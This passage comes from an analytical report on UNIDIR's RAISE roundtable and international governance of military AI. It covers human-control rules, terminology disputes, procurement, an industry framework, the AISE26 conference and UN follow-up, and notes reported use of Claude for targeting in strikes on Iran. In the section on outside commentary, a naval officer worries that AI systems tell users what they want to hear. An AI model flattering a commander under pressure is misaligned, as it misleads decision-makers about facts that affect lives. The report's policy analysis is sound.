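| Responsibility | Control | Strike | A named commander authorises each attack and can cancel it, and Sorter stores what the commander saw. |
| Dignity | Deliberation | Before authorisation | Two officers discuss the likely deaths before anyone authorises an attack. |

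Each rule leaves a gap that another one fills. The commander's signature shows who is responsible, but it doesn't reveal that the launcher left yesterday. The analyst may notice that the launcher is gone, but has no say in whether the deaths would be acceptable. A government that asked only for "meaningful human control" could adopt any one of these rules and claim to have met that standard.

Davidovic's questions clarify a rule without making it strict. A government could answer all three by saying that a commander's general intent covers a thousand attacks. Davidovic thought that "appropriate human intention" might sometimes be enough without a person pressing the final button. The UN Secretary-General took a firmer line in a message to the conference, insisting that humans must always keep control over decisions. States would have to settle that disagreement before the three questions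 could produce a common rule.

The war in Iran shows why the stage at which humans are involved matters. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) repeats a Washington Post figure of 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every minute and a half. Teams work in parallel and may have prepared many targets beforehand, so the average is not the time each review took. But Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review what the system gives them. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, was more concerned about whether anyone checks the results afterwards. The three rules for Sorter would not address his concern, because none of them applies after the strike.

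### Whether states must first agree on terms

In 2024, Afina and Persi Paoli called universal definitions unattainable and proposed a lexicon of the different ways terms are used. The conference reports are mixed on this point. In *Benchmark I*, Afina and Mannsperger cite Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who described informal talks between China and the United States. Delegates confused each other because one Chinese term covers both "AI safety" and "AI security", and because the two sides understood "automatic" and "autonomous" differently. Afina and Mannsperger conclude that governance requires a shared glossary, and that agreement on norms stays superficial without agreed definitions.

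In *Benchmark III*, on the human element, Afina and Mannsperger prioritize specificity over consensus on terms. Later in the report, they describe work on a common lexicon as in many respects a precondition for governance.

States could avoid much of the conflict by recording what terms mean before trying to agree on their meanings. The 2024 lexicon was supposed to do this. A glossary can record that one Chinese term has two English equivalents without either government changing its policy. Agreeing on a single meaning of "human control" is much harder. As Davidovic pointed out, states sometimes choose terms for political reasons, and "judgment" may suit a government that does not want "control" to restrict its operations.

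The rules for Sorter avoid this argument because none of them uses the disputed phrase "human control", but they depend on exact definitions of a few terms, such as the age of an image. Negotiators could therefore begin with a glossary that lists the different uses of each term, and agree on definitions only for the words that a particular rule needs. This would be consistent with the 2024 brief and with most of what the speakers said. Afina and Mannsperger do not describe this approach, though, and a diplomat who read only one of their reports could misunderstand UNIDIR's advice.

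### Who can judge a system

In *Benchmark III*, Afina and Mannsperger argue that states unable to assess AI systems for themselves cannot meaningfully govern them, even if they take part in every negotiation. Small states mostly buy AI security systems from abroad, after the developers have made the main design choices. Jason Dass of the attorney general's office in Trinidad and Tobago, one of the paper's sources, asked whether courts could accept evidence from facial recognition software, a question that rules written for armies do not answer. Confidentiality terms in Latin America often prevent researchers from finding out what is under development and what risks it carries, according to Francisco Rodríguez of the research institute FLACSO Ecuador.

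The argument is right about the weakness of these states but goes slightly too far. A government without a test laboratory can still refuse a purchase, forbid a particular use or share a laboratory with its neighbours, but it can't check the seller's claims. Sully thought many organisations in charge of buying AI have the same problem, because technical courses teach people to build AI systems but rarely to make them fail.

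Pak Shun Ng of Singapore's defence ministry objected to training that covers only risks and sometimes drifts towards calls for bans. Ng wanted governments to weigh risks against opportunities using their own knowledge, without relying on outsiders' conclusions. This is a fair complaint about a course that warns officials of dangers without teaching them to compare products. However, the companies selling the products already promote the opportunities, so a balanced course would need independent evidence of benefits as well as of harm.

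Ng also considered policymakers, commanders and diplomats the main audience for training, ahead of technical specialists. Sully's point about testing suggests that specialists should come first. A small ministry probably needs some of each, since an official who knows what to ask a supplier still needs an engineer to check the answer.

Omran Sharaf, the United Arab Emirates' assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, described another approach, in which his country developed satellites jointly with South Korean partners and shared the intellectual property. Such partnerships can teach a country's engineers far more than buying the technology would, but few small states could afford them.

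### Technical claims that have dated

Some of the technical claims were already too sweeping in March 2025. Avishan Bodjnoud of UN Peace Operations described a project that uses a language model to give peacekeepers access to lessons from past missions. In their summary, Afina and Mannsperger write that language models "cannot be used for real-time operational decision support", because their training data stops at a certain date.

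The training data does stop, but the conclusion does not follow, because developers can connect a model to a search tool or database that adds current documents to its input when somebody asks a question. Developers were doing this well before AISE25, and by 2026 leading models routinely searched for information, ran code and operated other software.

Military practice has also made the claim outdated. Olson's *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations during the strikes on Iran. The Soufan Center's *AI Integration in Operation Epic Fury and Cascading Effects* (2026) explains how this probably worked: Palantir's platforms combine streams of intelligence and let analysts query a language model. Georgia Tech describes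 Claude and Maven together as a tool for real-time targeting.

Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) cautions that the exact use of Maven is unclear. These accounts show that a language model was used in live operations despite its training cut-off, but not how well Claude performed or how much officers relied on it.

Paree Zarolia of Google gave a better reason for caution, which is that language models predict likely words and so can produce plausible statements that are false. Afina and Mannsperger add that the models are not information-retrieval systems. That is still true of a model on its own, but it poorly describes a product that combines a model with search. Search reduces invented answers without eliminating them, and it makes the product depend on the documents it finds, so a target file that is years out of date may lead to an outdated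 answer.

*Benchmark II*'s account of Maven is also out of date. It describes how the Pentagon started the project in 2017, reportedly by adapting a commercial image-recognition program, but does not mention the system's use in Iran three and a half months before publication. Afina and Mannsperger did update the diplomatic material, adding details of UN documents and meetings that came after AISE25. The reports could reasonably keep the old technical claims as a record of what people said in March 2025. But UNIDIR also meant the reports as a starting point for the 2026 conference, and for that purpose the claims needed a note on what had changed.

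## What was carried out and how the work was received

Six proposals in the 2024 brief were specific enough for outsiders to check. Afina and Persi Paoli assigned the first three in the table below to UNIDIR. By mid-2026, UNIDIR's staff had produced partial substitutes for three of the six, mostly outside RAISE.

| 2024 proposal | Closest result | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Living lexicon | None; UNIDIR still planned one in June 2026 | – |
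| Living taxonomy of risks | A taxonomy from 2023, before RAISE existed | Another UNIDIR project |
| Map of agreements and disagreements | Reports on regional consultations and on AISE25 | UNIDIR, partly under RAISE |
| Study of data practices | A 2024 paper on data governance | Two UNIDIR researchers, for a Canadian think tank |
| Procurement guidelines | None; some related data in 2026 | UNIDIR, for REAIM |
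| Global expert network | None | – |

The lexicon is the clearest case of a proposal not carried out, because UNIDIR had promised to lead the work itself. In UNIDIR's *A new home for AI governance* (2026), an interview from 21 months after the brief, Persi Paoli still described an AI security lexicon as something the institute would produce. After AISE25, researchers from the Peace Research Institute Oslo reported on its website that "responsible AI" and "AI assurance" still lacked clear definitions.

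UNIDIR's *AI and International Security* (2023) set out a taxonomy of AI risks five months before RAISE first met. It was the first phase of a project on confidence-building measures, not the living document that the brief proposed.

In March 2025 UNIDIR said that it was documenting where views on AI in security and defence converge and differ. The results are spread over several reports, although the brief called for a single map built on the lexicon and the taxonomy. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026) summarises five regional consultations held before the A Coruña summit and lists states' priorities. *Benchmark I* covers agreement and tension among the speakers at AISE25.

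*Bytes and Battles* (2024), which Afina and Sarah Grand-Clément, another UNIDIR researcher, wrote for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, is the nearest match to the data study. It came out a month after the brief, so they had probably begun it before the brief was published. The paper describes the steps in handling data, from collection and labelling to transfer and deletion, and looks for lessons in civilian rules. EU data protection law, for instance, lets governments restrict people's rights for defence purposes, but only where each restriction is necessary and proportionate. This covers a good part of what the brief called for. The brief also called for research across regions on how developers and armed forces handle military data now, which civilian examples can't provide.

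UNIDIR's list of its work on AI, *Artificial intelligence and autonomy*, includes no procurement guidelines among the publications from July 2025 to June 2026. Afina provides figures on which assurances participants in the consultations would prioritise when buying different kinds of military AI. A ministry could use these figures to draft guidelines, but they are not contract terms. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute has taken up procurement independently. Its *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* argues that purchasing can put responsible AI into practice only if states deliberately design it to do so.

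UNIDIR has also worked on some of the brief's other themes, but has not presented the results as RAISE's. In June 2026 it published a compendium of scenarios in which armed forces might use LAWS in the air, on land or at sea, each with questions about humanitarian law. States could use these to prepare the legal positions and tabletop exercises that the brief recommended. UNIDIR also mentions work on decommissioning and draft guidelines for national strategies. RAISE itself has mainly carried out the recommendations for dialogue, through its roundtables and conferences.

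### The industry framework

In February 2026, at the REAIM summit in A Coruña, UNIDIR and the UN human rights office (OHCHR) began drafting a Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain. UNIDIR (2026) announced it as a set of voluntary guidelines, which suggests a finished text, but the project's own page, UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain*, calls it "proposed", describes most of its content in the future tense and invites contributors. In June UNIDIR still described it as under joint development.

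The planned output is a set of principles with practical guidelines for companies. The project page highlights design choices, data practices, testing, and maintenance after delivery, since a company's decisions at each stage can affect how reliable a system is and whom it harms. The guidelines should also describe responsible procurement for governments. They will draw on existing international law and on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies should avoid contributing to abuses.

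UNIDIR names RAISE among several initiatives that the framework will build on. The three contributors UNIDIR identifies, Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation, all have people on RAISE's member list. The framework also resembles the code of conduct that the 2024 brief suggested as one option, but RAISE's members have not adopted it as their own.

HCSS says an international norm is more likely to take hold if the main players can accept it, somebody can check compliance, and somebody can enforce it. Voluntary guidelines are easy to accept, particularly as contributing to this framework implies neither endorsement nor a binding commitment. Checking and enforcement would probably have to come from customers. A defence ministry could write the guidelines into a contract, ask for the test records and withhold payment if the supplier didn't provide them. Without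 something like that, a company could endorse the framework for its reputation and carry on as before. HCSS says some states do this with norms they have accepted.

UNIDIR and OHCHR also held a closed meeting with companies at the summit. Participants could use what they heard but not reveal who said it. The topics included gaps in assurance and ways customers might misuse products. Companies are more likely to discuss such problems in private, but outsiders cannot tell which firms influenced the draft, and some contributors have chosen to stay off the public list.

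### AISE26 and the Centre of Excellence

AISE26 has produced no published conclusions that a government could act on. UNIDIR's *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2026* (2026) provides the programme and a recording, but no agreed text or report. A report may follow, since those on AISE25 came out long after the event.

The programme shows how the discussion had moved on. Several talks dealt with agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. One was about what "a human in the loop" means when software retains information from earlier work and reorders its own priorities. Others covered deepfakes of prisoners of war and the influence of investors. *Benchmark II* had called for measurable thresholds of trustworthiness from the 2026 conference. AISE26 had sessions on testing and assurance, but UNIDIR has not published any thresholds from them.

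Companies that make or supply military systems were more visible at the conference than on RAISE's member list. The German defence firm Helsing and the Norwegian arms maker Kongsberg joined Microsoft and OHCHR on a panel about turning international norms into industry practice, and Palantir gave a demonstration. Phaedra Boinodiris of IBM ran an exercise throughout the conference to collect participants' requirements for governing AI. On the second afternoon she presented a "live requirements blueprint", which may be the closest thing to a joint product.

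UNIDIR says the conference "reached over 320,000 people worldwide" but does not say how it counted them. The figure is not comparable with the attendance UNIDIR reported for 2025.

UNIDIR launched its Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security the same week, as a permanent platform for research, dialogue and practical help to governments. UNIDIR runs the centre with advice from a council. Anyone committed to the subject can join the centre's Forum. Switzerland and Pakistan took part in a briefing before the launch, according to Digital Watch.

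This leaves RAISE's role unclear. On 4 June UNIDIR (2026) said that AISE26 would take place under RAISE, with Microsoft as co-sponsor, but its page on the conference series now describes the event as part of the centre's work, "building on" RAISE. The centre is the umbrella for UNIDIR's work on AI, yet UNIDIR's page about it does not mention the roundtable. Like RAISE, the Forum brings together officials, companies, academics and civil society. UNIDIR could sensibly use the Forum for open discussion and RAISE for drafting by a smaller group, but it has not announced any such division.

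The staff have also changed. By November 2026 the centre's page listed Francesca Bosco as acting head of the Security and Technology Programme. The team list included Afina but not Persi Paoli, the brief's other author.

### How the UN took up the subject

The consultation under resolution 79/239 led to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2025, A/80/78), which reproduces replies from the European Union and 31 states, not including the United States. The Secretary-General does not mention RAISE in the 66 paragraphs of summary and conclusions, but says in the summary that states had taken part in activities organised by UNIDIR, without specifying which.

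Microsoft cited RAISE in its reply as evidence of its involvement in multi-stakeholder work. It was the only company whose reply appears in the report, although the consultation had invited industry to contribute. UNIDIR did not mention RAISE in its reply. Individual governments may have mentioned it in theirs, but the summary leaves out a great deal.

Many of the ideas in the summary resemble those in the 2024 brief. States wanted rules to cover a system's whole life, including procurement and decommissioning, and called for data governance and common understandings of terms. These similarities are weak evidence that the brief influenced states, because the resolution they were replying to already referred to the whole life cycle and the Seoul blueprint covered many of the same topics. UNIDIR had also written a briefing note to help states prepare their replies. The summary does not include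 a more distinctive idea from the brief, repeated legal reviews, and mentions only reviews of new weapons.

That idea does appear in UNIDIR's reply, which recommends "iterative legal reviews" alongside data governance and life cycle management. The brief's most traceable influence is therefore on later advice from the institute that published it. UNIDIR also went further than the brief, which had left open whether states should agree a voluntary code or a treaty. It now proposed an order of work:

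- The UN would set up a regular forum on military AI.
- States would use it to agree core principles.
- They would later turn those principles into voluntary norms, perhaps through a code of conduct or political declaration.
- Technical documents, for example on testing, would supplement the norms where necessary.

UNIDIR published a fuller version, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications for International Peace*, in July 2025. Neither text is a RAISE recommendation, although the same programme produced them.

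The Secretary-General asked states to take concrete steps towards a "dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI, but they agreed to something smaller. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, records that the General Assembly decided to hold informal exchanges in 2026. These took place over three days in June under resolution 80/58. GCSP thinks they could lead to a more permanent forum, but expects difficulty because so many initiatives already exist and the great powers are reluctant to make norms together.

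### Who has commented on RAISE

Very little published comment on RAISE is independent. *Bytes and Battles*, which mentions the roundtable in a footnote, was written by UNIDIR researchers. Microsoft helped to found RAISE and partly funds it. UNIDIR's other references to RAISE, such as its statement that talks with Tsinghua University in A Coruña built on the roundtable, describe its own work.

These citations do not show that anyone followed the advice. The closest a senior official came to an endorsement was the Secretary-General's message to AISE25, which UNIDIR's *A landmark forum for AI governance in security and defence* describes as supporting the conference. The message did not endorse the 30 recommendations. No public evidence has emerged that a government or company adopted any of them because of the brief.

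Independent researchers at Queen Mary University of London, the Asser Institute and two other universities told the Secretary-General that AI tools which support military decisions lack a forum comparable to the one for LAWS. RAISE was set up partly to address this gap, but the researchers suggested the General Assembly's First Committee and the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, an expert body that grew out of REAIM, as suitable places for the discussion.

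Outsiders could question RAISE's members at its session at the Internet Governance Forum in June 2025. Afina moderated, and the three panellists, Jingjie He, Michael Karimian and Alexi Drew, all belong to the group. According to Digital Watch's *WS #123 Responsible AI in Security Governance Risks and Innovation* (2025), they agreed that governments, companies, civil society and individuals share responsibility for governing AI.

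Audience members asked the harder questions. George Aden Maggett, a judge at Egypt's Supreme Court, asked who is responsible when companies in rich countries control technology that kills civilians in poorer ones. The panel answered that everyone shares responsibility, which is reasonable for preventing harm but doesn't help a court or a victim's family decide whom to hold liable. Bagus Jatmiko, an Indonesian naval officer, worried that AI systems tell users what they want to hear, which could mislead a commander under pressure. The training that the brief recommends might make officers more sceptical, but developers would also have to test for the fault and correct it.

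Press coverage of AISE25 also came from sources close to the event. Global Issues carried a report from UN News, the UN's own news service, but it included some frank remarks from companies. David Sully of Advai said that principles for military AI don't explain how developers should carry them out, and that nobody wants to address how to police international rules. Arnaud Valli of Comand AI acknowledged that a private company also looks for profit. PRIO's researchers, several of whom spoke at the conference, reported that experts wanted to move from broad discussion to concrete policy recommendations, although the brief had offered 30 six months earlier.

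### Objections and replies

RAISE has drawn little independent comment, so most of the relevant criticism concerns military AI policy in general. One exception is an unsigned post on the Robotic Warfare Blog (2024), which names RAISE and argues that security-focused forums tend to treat questions of responsibility as questions of risk management, and may let "vested interests declare restraint" while they carry on as usual. One anonymous post is weak evidence of wider opinion, but its concern is worth considering for any forum that a technology company helps to fund.

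Peace groups have wider concerns about the role of companies. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF, 2025) warned the Secretary-General about war profiteering from military AI, but did not direct the objection at RAISE. UNIDIR answers that developers know things governments need to know. The Secretary-General agrees, writing that outside views matter particularly for AI because the private sector drives most of the innovation. Many states also favoured consulting companies and civil society, though it was stressed that states alone should make the decisions. RAISE respects that limit, since it only advises. Advice can still favour a sponsor by leaving things out. UNIDIR could reduce this concern by publishing members' objections alongside future recommendations.

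Others object to relying on voluntary rules. In their replies to the Secretary-General, governments disagreed widely on this issue. Serbia wanted mandatory legal and ethical frameworks. The Republic of Korea, the other RAISE funder named in the 2024 brief, considered legally binding instruments premature. Russia thought it too early even for principles of "responsible" use, a concept it attributed to Western countries and said had no basis in international law.

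UNIDIR replies that voluntary norms can provide a foundation for later agreements. That is a fair argument while states remain so far apart, because waiting for a treaty could mean having no shared rules for years. But nothing obliges states to negotiate those later agreements, and governments that are content with voluntary norms may see no reason to go further.

The complaint about duplication has the most support. Several governments warned the Secretary-General about fragmentation, and HCSS had counted seven international initiatives on military AI in September 2024. Persi Paoli accepts that there are many AI initiatives but says relatively few deal with peace and security. UNIDIR adds that its new centre will provide continuity between summits and UN meetings and make it easier for developing countries to take part. These services are useful, but UNIDIR now runs RAISE, a Forum and a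 yearly conference for much the same people, so some of the duplication is within the institute.

Russia's conduct offers some support for UNIDIR's case. In its reply, Russia called the REAIM summits divisive and opposed creating more forums on military AI. Yet the Russian diplomat Denis Zhuikov spoke at AISE26 on a panel with diplomats from Brazil and Egypt. China's Shen Jian also appeared there, with the French and South Korean ambassadors.
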